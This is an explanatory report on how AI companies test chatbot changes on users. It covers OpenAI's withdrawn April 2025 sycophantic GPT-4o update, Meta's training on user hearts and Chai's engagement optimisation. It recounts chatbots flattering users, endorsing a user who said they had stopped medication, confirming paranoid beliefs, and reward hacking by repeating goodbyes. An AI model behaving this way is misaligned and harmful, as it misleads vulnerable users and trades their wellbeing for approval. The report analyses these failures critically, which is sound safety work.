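# Testing AI features on users: what product experiments and withdrawals show about harm

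## How companies test AI features on the people who use them

Companies that run AI products, such as chatbots, image generators and the summaries above search results, change them constantly and test many of the changes on existing users. Some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares what the two groups do. Sometimes the company releases a change to everyone and withdraws it if it causes trouble. Companies call this experimentation or product development, but it also reveals harms. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began withdrawing an update four days after it had started releasing it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and urged impulsive actions. How much a company can learn about harm from its users depends on how it releases a change and what it measures.

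### Three ways to try a change on users

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. The users who keep the existing version form the control group. Because chance decides who gets which version, the groups are alike on average in everything else, and a school holiday or a news event affects them all. If the groups behave differently by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference. The method is a randomised controlled trial applied to software, and large internet companies run thousands of these tests. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reported that the networking site LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 experiments a year.

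A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users while the company watches for problems. Its purpose is to find out whether a feature breaks something, whereas an A/B test is meant to find out whether the feature succeeds. The rollout relies on a feature flag, a switch in the software that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without a new release. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe the system used at Uber, the ride-hailing company. In their example, the feature reaches 1% of the target users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, one stage a day. If a measure gets worse, such as the share of sessions in which the app crashes, the developers receive an alert, and they or the system can turn the feature off for everyone.

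Whether a rollout has a control group depends on the company. On the first day of an Uber rollout, 1% of users get the feature, another 1% serve as the control group, and the remaining 98% stay outside the experiment. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) treats phased releases as a sequence of A/B tests in which the group with the new version keeps growing. A company can also raise the percentage without a control group and watch its dashboards, but then it can only compare the results with past data. Even Uber has no control group from the fifth day, when everyone has the feature.

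A company that launches a feature to everyone and withdraws it later has no control group. It can compare this week's figures with last week's, but if complaints rise, it cannot easily tell whether the cause is the new feature, another release in the same week or something in the news. Zhao and colleagues count releasing to all users at once among the improper ways to ship software, and they add that a faulty feature can reach a great many people even if the company reverts it in good time. Returning users to the earlier version is called a rollback. A rollback can be quick if a flag controls the feature, but rolling back a whole model takes longer. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to complete its rollback in April 2025.

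### One change, from training to rollback

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to end answers with an offer to continue. After answering a question about flights to Lisbon, for instance, it would offer to draft a packing list. The team behind the change hopes it will help people get more done. But it could harm someone who writes to the chatbot at three in the morning about a breakup, by inviting them to keep talking every time they might have stopped.

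The change starts in training. OpenAI's account of its own practice gives a fair idea of the steps. Developers take a base model, train it on examples of ideal responses, and then run reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model responds to prompts, each response receives a score called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI's signals cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For the invented change, researchers might add a signal that favours a relevant closing offer, and they would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the other signals. OpenAI also tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. If the closing offers reach users in a combined update, an A/B test measures the effect of the whole update but doesn't show which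 part caused it.

The next stage is offline evaluation, in which staff test the model on prepared prompts, without live users. At OpenAI these tests cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and employees also talk to the candidate model to get a feel for it, which they call "vibe checks". Some safety evaluations can block a release. In May 2025 these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while evaluations of hallucination (false statements made with confidence) and deception served more to track progress. OpenAI also checked answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. The most advanced models go through red-teaming too, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. An offer to keep chatting would probably pass all these tests. Prepared prompts also differ from real conversations, and *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*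 (2025) shows that the same question can get a markedly different answer in a user's own chat session than in a test with no earlier conversation.

Companies can also use offline scores to decide which changes to test live, since live tests take time and users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. Researchers trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would come back within six hours, scored each candidate version's answers to 4,832 fixed cases, and checked the scores against 27 A/B tests on a deployed assistant. In eight later tests, which supplied 113 comparisons between a new version and a control, the raw score pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. A corrected score, which also used other information, mainly whether the new version came from a higher or lower tier of model than the old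 one, never pointed in the wrong direction. Meta's researchers can therefore forecast the direction of many of their A/B tests, but they are forecasting engagement, which rises even when users return because they are distressed.

The candidate then goes to a small share of users, say 1%, in an A/B test. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and patterns of use. Li and colleagues wait seven days to measure engagement and call randomised tests the "decision standard" for whether a change improves it. Somebody still has to decide, preferably before the test, which results would be good enough.

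Spotify, the music-streaming company, has an unusually explicit rule for deciding whether to release a change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes it. At least one success metric, a measure the team wants to improve, must improve by a statistically significant amount, and no guardrail metric may get worse by more than a set tolerance. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses minutes of podcasts as the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. The team also tracks the share of users whose app crashes and checks that the two test groups are the expected sizes, since a mismatch suggests that the experiment is broken.

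When a fall in a metric counts as harm, a guardrail test starts from the assumption that the change lowers that metric by at least the maximum loss the company will tolerate. The change passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. For crashes, Schultzberg and colleagues instead use a deterioration test, which starts from the assumption that the change does no damage and raises an alarm only if the data show otherwise. With few users and noisy data, a harmless change can easily fail the guardrail test, and a harmful one can easily pass the deterioration test. A company's statement that it "saw no sign of harm" may therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on which test it ran.

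For the closing offers, the main metric might be how many days a week people return, and the guardrails might be response time, thumbs-down ratings and cancellations. Nobody would notice the night-time conversations unless someone had thought to count them. On who decides, Xu and colleagues report that engineers and product managers take most of the steps at LinkedIn, and Spotify's rule produces a recommendation on whether to ship. A failed guardrail need not determine the decision either. In *AgentX* (2026), an account of AI agents that run and judge A/B tests on recommender systems, guardrails mainly flag risks for human review, to avoid stifling useful changes.

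If the offers raise the main metric and no guardrail fails, the company widens the release. Xu and colleagues found that a change at LinkedIn took four steps on average to reach everyone, at about six days a step. They advise going quickly through the small steps, which exist to limit damage, and staying at least a week at 50%, where the measurement is most precise. If a share q of users gets the new version and everyone else is the control group, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest when q is one half. The variance is about 25 times larger at 1% than at 50%, so the margin of error is about five times wider. A test on 1% of users will usually expose a plainly broken feature, but it can easily miss a modest effect, good or bad.

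Some companies keep a small group, perhaps 5% of users, on the old version for over a month to see whether an effect lasts. Xu and colleagues say that most of these long holdouts ended without anyone learning anything from them.

The company can reverse the rollout at any step. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which concerns AI systems for businesses, describes an automatic version in which the new model gets perhaps 10% of live traffic and the system withdraws it if its metrics worsen. Elsewhere a person turns the feature on or off, which now takes very little effort. OpenAI gives "Turn on this feature gate for all users" as a sample request on a page about connecting experiment software to Codex, its coding agent. But in the invented case the metrics look fine, so the push for a rollback would have to come from a complaint, a journalist, or an employee who happens to use the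 chatbot at night. Whoever decides would then have to weigh a few individual accounts against metrics that show improvement.

### OpenAI's purchase of Statsig

The software behind that sample request comes from Statsig, which sold tools for A/B tests and feature flags. OpenAI was already a customer when it agreed to buy the company in September 2025. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the platform had "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". The announcement gave no price, but The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig* cites Bloomberg's figure of $1.1 billion. *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025) adds that OpenAI paid entirely in stock and took on 150 employees. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became head of product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex.

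OpenAI gave up Statsig's business with other companies in May 2026, when the analytics firm Amplitude took over Statsig's brand and customers. Amplitude's chief executive, Spenser Skates, announced the deal in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership*. The team that had built the product stayed at OpenAI, according to MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* (2026). A later OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, describes Statsig as becoming "a company-wide standard", with users that include the teams for ChatGPT, subscriptions and "model measurement". Other companies can buy similar tools. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, now lets engineers compare versions of an AI agent on real traffic.

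### Safety testing that goes by another name

A safety test exposes something to a possible hazard and yields evidence about that hazard. An A/B test of a chatbot can do both, whatever the company calls it. If the invented chatbot has ten million users, the 1% test exposes a hundred thousand of them to the closing offers, and its records may well contain signs of whether some of them were harmed.

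Companies acknowledge that they use experiments to test for the cruder hazards, which are mostly crashes, outages, lost revenue and users who leave. Xu and colleagues list reducing risk to users and the business among the reasons to experiment, and Uber's rollouts exist for that purpose. When the hazard is an effect on someone's beliefs, mood or relationships, companies usually don't acknowledge that they are testing for safety. They state no hypothesis about harm, don't ask for consent and seldom publish results. Schultzberg and colleagues compare guardrail metrics to the safety endpoints of clinical trials, and the two are statistically alike. But researchers running a drug trial have to name the injuries they will look for, while a product team with no particular injury in mind has little reason to choose a metric that would reveal one. Its test can therefore show no harm simply because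 the team didn't measure it.

When companies publish anything about these tests, they tend to describe their methods. Li and colleagues give far more detail than usual, but the outcome they report is engagement, and they anonymise the results and withhold the coefficients of their formula.

Some firms acknowledge the practice. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations would not catch everything and that with subtle matters such as tone "real-world use helps us spot problems". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes from then on. Learning about safety from release in this way is called iterative deployment, and the policy has critics. OpenAI also planned, for some updates, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users would try a model before launch and comment on it.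 These users would at least know that they were testing something, but as volunteers with an interest in chatbots they would be a poor sample of the people a change is most likely to hurt.

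## The 2025 ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

The update behind these promises was a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. People who tried it in an A/B test preferred it, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days of release. The company first explained the withdrawal publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then published a longer post-mortem later that week, on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It agrees with the company's account on most points but makes the internal warnings sound much more specific.

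### From release to rollback

Signs of trouble appeared before the update. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some believed it was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI already had a team that investigated misuse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

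OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished releasing it to all users on Friday 25 April. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". LinkedIn, by comparison, typically spends about six days on each step of a rollout. Any harm from the ChatGPT update that took a week to develop would have appeared only after everyone had the new version.

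Users began complaining at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several user-reported exchanges that were more worrying. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT's reply included the words "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Some of these users were clearly testing how far the chatbot would go. They could recognise flattery and post it online for others to laugh at, but someone who believed it would have had no reason to do so.

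OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was the fastest repair available because it needed no retraining. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the original prompt may have contributed to the problem. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

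### What each check found

The update had gone through every kind of check OpenAI normally used. Engineers had built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tested those versions on users, and the winner was one that staff came to call HH.

OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good", but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had reason to think a sycophancy test might be useful, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and its competitor Anthropic had developed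 a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The model also passed its safety evaluations. These focused on malicious users, so they could easily miss a model that encourages someone to stop taking a medicine when they sincerely ask whether they should. The test questions about suicide helped little more, because a model can answer a direct question about suicide well and still agree too readily with someone who never uses the word.

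Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI calls the test small but does not give the number of users or the size of the effect. It later admitted that the test lacked the right signals to show the sycophancy, so a larger test would have estimated more precisely how much people liked HH but still missed the problem.

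Daily return is also an unreliable measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended it by saying that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But in the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Even so, a rise in daily return could mean that more people found ChatGPT useful or that more people had come to depend on it, and the A/B test could not show which.

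Only the experts who talked to the model by hand had doubts. According to OpenAI, some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. But employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

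The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI meant only that nobody had put sycophancy on the testers' list in advance. The difference matters because overruling a vague feeling that something is off is an understandable mistake, while overruling colleagues who have correctly named the problem is a worse one. The more damaging account comes from employees, many of them anonymous, who already knew the outcome when they gave it, so they may remember their warnings as clearer than they were.

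OpenAI described its decision as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers were at a disadvantage from the start because they objected to sycophancy, which OpenAI had no way of measuring. They could not support their objection with numbers, as those who favoured the launch could.

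### How users' ratings changed the training

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

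Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks whether to give up a job to open the soggy cereal café, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The signal from user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings, the combined scores are:

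- candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. If w starts at 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.74 to 0.58. One adjustment raises w to 0.35, and the candid answer still leads, by about 0.70 to 0.64. A second adjustment of the same size raises w to 0.5, where the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65 and training starts to make flattery more likely. Either adjustment would have looked harmless if the engineers had tested it alone.

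According to OpenAI, the update combined the new signal with changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other changes, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part", while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report with less hedging that staff found the cause to be too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI could check this by training the same model again without the new signal and comparing the two, but neither of its post-mortems reports such an experiment.

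If the explanation is right, it also accounts for how little protection the A/B test gave. OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings as one of the measures in the test, so the test was more a repeat measurement of the training target than an independent check. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure, even though the flattery made it unsafe to release.

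In its first post-mortem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". A thumbs-up is a judgement on one answer, usually made within seconds. A user might be pleased with every answer over a month of conversations and still come to believe something false and dangerous.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, which staff called GG. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but Altman had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose not to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI later reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document on safety testing that accompanied its next default model, that it had adjusted GG's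 system prompt. It added that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in training.

A better metric in the April A/B test might not have solved the problem. The control group would normally have been using GG, so even with a perfect measure of sycophancy, the test would have compared one overly flattering model with another. It could have shown that HH was worse, and perhaps stopped the launch, but a difference between two groups cannot show that both versions are bad for people. For that, OpenAI would have needed a fixed standard of acceptable behaviour.

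GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. Over that spring and summer, ChatGPT persuaded an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

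These cases are not evidence about HH alone. Everyone had HH for about three days before the rollback began, while some of the conversations that drew people in lasted for weeks or months. The best-known death came about two weeks before HH's release. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March and died on 11 April, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing his parents.

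No one can calculate a rate of harm from the 50 cases either, because reporters went looking for them, and with hundreds of millions of users, some people would have had a crisis while using ChatGPT whatever it told them. The transcripts are better evidence than the count, since they show what ChatGPT told people who were already losing touch with reality. They also suggest that the April rollback removed the version people were laughing at but left a less conspicuous form of the same problem for another three months.

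### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its two post-mortems OpenAI made a long list of commitments. Besides the opt-in "alpha" tests and the announcement of even subtle updates, it promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement
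- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction
- let users choose between several default personalities
- explain the known limitations of each update when announcing it

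OpenAI's clearest progress has been in measuring sycophancy. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In an offline evaluation, where lower scores are better, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses to real users in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% among paying users.

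OpenAI could therefore have looked for sycophancy in an A/B test in April if it had built the measure by then. For GPT-5, OpenAI published the relative fall in sycophancy without the starting level, so readers can't tell how common it still was. If one response in ten had been sycophantic before, a 69% fall would leave about three in a hundred, still a great many for a service of ChatGPT's size. Because OpenAI had trained the model on a sycophancy score, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. Georgetown Law had warned a week before GPT-5's release that models might develop a more skilful sycophancy that is harder to catch.

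Outside researchers also found an improvement in October 2025, when the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the New York Times that GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A random sample of single responses is unlikely to reveal such patterns, because each response may look reasonable when read alone.

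OpenAI widened its standard tests in the months that followed. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety testing. It also reported that an update to GPT-5, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, had cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. A month later, OpenAI confirmed in the GPT-5.1 system card that both subjects were now part of the safety review before release. It was still using the mental health tests in August 2026, when it reported running them on an update to GPT-5.6 at the model's lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way. It also published its first tests of behaviour towards users under 18. For GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, OpenAI tested the model on difficult requests drawn from real use and found its responses safer than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

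OpenAI's first promise, to let a tester's judgement block a launch, is much harder to check. System cards cover only models that OpenAI released, so if testers' doubts had stopped a model that users liked, the public would probably never hear of it. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. The later cards address some of that criticism, but the measurements in them are OpenAI's own. Just after the rollback, Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that dealing fully with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

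The commercial pressure that favoured HH remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the older model, and OpenAI soon let customers choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the memo he linked to set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That measure is close to the one on which HH had won.

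### The lawsuits

Courts are now considering whether GPT-4o was a defective product, though few of the claims depend on the April update. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had made their son psychologically dependent on it and validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it.

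Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Their claims go well beyond what OpenAI has admitted about HH. The post-mortem covers one update that OpenAI withdrew within days, while the plaintiffs object to the design of GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept in service. In their request to have the cases heard together, they list sycophancy alongside ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and constant availability as features that foster dependence.

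A judge granted that request in February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers twelve California cases, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. In August the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate wrongful death case is proceeding in federal court, where a judge refused in April to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

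State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. Their main accusation is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and increase engagement. The public record on HH supports a weaker charge, that OpenAI trusted its engagement figures over its own testers. OpenAI says the effects were unintended. In a statement responding to the eight states, it said that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

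The litigation may reveal facts that the post-mortems left out. Georgetown Law asked who authorised the April release, what result would have been bad enough to stop it, and how OpenAI told users afterwards that the answers they received might have been harmful. Plaintiffs can seek internal messages and test records before trial, and those records should show how specific the Model Behavior team's warning was.

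## Why user approval is a poor measure of harm

HH won its A/B test partly because users enjoyed the behaviour that made it unsafe. Users rate an answer by whether they liked it, so harmful behaviour that feels pleasant at the time raises the rating. Any company that chooses between versions of a product by ratings or return visits may therefore pick the more harmful one.

### How the worse version wins

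Suppose a company tests a warmer version of its chatbot. With the old version, 70% of ratings are thumbs-up. With the new one, the figure rises to 72% among 98% of users, who get much the same help in a friendlier tone. The other 2% are in some kind of crisis, and the new version agrees with whatever they fear or plan. Everyone rates equally often. The overall result depends on how the 2% feel about their treatment:

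- if they dislike it and their approval falls to 20%: 0.98 × 72% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 71.0%
- if they enjoy it and their approval rises to 90%: 0.98 × 72% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 72.4%

The new version wins whether or not the 2% like it. Even if none of them ever gave a thumbs-up, the average would still be 70.6%. If they dislike it, the company could find the problem by looking at their ratings separately, provided it knew who they were.

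If the users in most danger enjoy the new version, separating out their ratings would mislead the company further, because they would look like its happiest customers. Their ratings would also increase the new version's lead, since its average would have been only 72.0% if they had rated it like everyone else. A guardrail metric on thumbs-down ratings wouldn't help, because the overall share of thumbs-down falls whether or not these users enjoy the new version. Measuring return visits has the same weakness.

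### Training for hearts and long conversations

Companies also train models to win approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained one model to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward signal in training the chatbot.

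The researchers trained three versions with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores below come from an offline evaluation by a model trained on expert annotators' preferences.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
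|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a shortcut its developers didn't intend. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and in Meta's data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish or "ok". This was silly enough to notice easily, but the other main change, a more cheerful tone, is much harder to recognise as a fault.

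The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% rise is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 1% to 19%. The researchers calculated that margin as if every prompt were independent, although one person may send many. The paper's summary of its results presents helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness and lower safety scores for both versions trained on hearts.

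Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are likely to share their feelings with the chatbot. The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Removing such examples from its training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety signal to compensate. They advise using predicted hearts only alongside other checks, because the measure mainly captures positive tone. Their measurements could not show whether the people who came for relationship support were better off.

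Chai Research had optimised for engagement more directly two years earlier. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the chatbot draft four replies each time and send the one a second model scored as most engaging. In live A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer.

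In a 30-day test, Chai compared definitions of an engaging reply. When the second model predicted only whether the user would keep talking, conversations became 23.6% longer and retention, the share of users still active on day 30, rose by 12.1%. When it predicted only whether the user would accept a reply without asking for another, conversations became 3.6% longer and retention rose by 24.7%. Combining the two predictions raised retention by 30.3%. Chai therefore kept more users by avoiding replies they disliked than by prolonging their conversations, which suggests that signs of annoyance are useful information.

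Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer because they are enjoying themselves. None of their measures (conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention) could show when people kept talking because they were lonely or distressed. Chai's follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align" with what is of interest, but the measure it adds, time spent per visiting user, has the same problem.

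### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Experiments outside the product can measure what a live test leaves out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

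In the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. That willingness fell further in the imagined disputes, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

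An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would have favored the flattering chatbot. It also wouldn't have measured the effect on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't rate the conversation.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other version's criticism. Someone told for eight rounds that they behaved unacceptably may become too ready to apologise. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation and didn't check what people did later.

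The finding about approval is better supported, because people preferred the version that agreed with them in all three experiments. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI significantly changed how far it swayed them, even though they trusted the AI less than a supposed human adviser. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 commercial and open models without special instructions. The models' replies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and sided with the user in 51% of the disputes in which the forum had found the user at fault.

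### How people rated conversations that could mislead them

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential". Anthropic reports severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, to replace moral judgement in about 1 in 2,100, and to lead people to act against their values in about 1 in 6,000. In some of the worst conversations, people believed that a network of enemies was stalking them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED".

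The researchers ran the same classifier on a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average when people appeared to regret acting on Claude's advice or adopting its moral judgements. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then written that "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average among people who had adopted a false belief.

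The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method, since the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more troubling. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people again a week later might well reveal that they regret sending a message. It would do little to detect harm to someone who still believes a conspiracy theory, because they think the chatbot was right.

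These correlations come from feedback that users chose to give, and users who give feedback may differ from those who don't. The researchers also couldn't know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. But they found the same pattern in every subject area, so more generous ratings in conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

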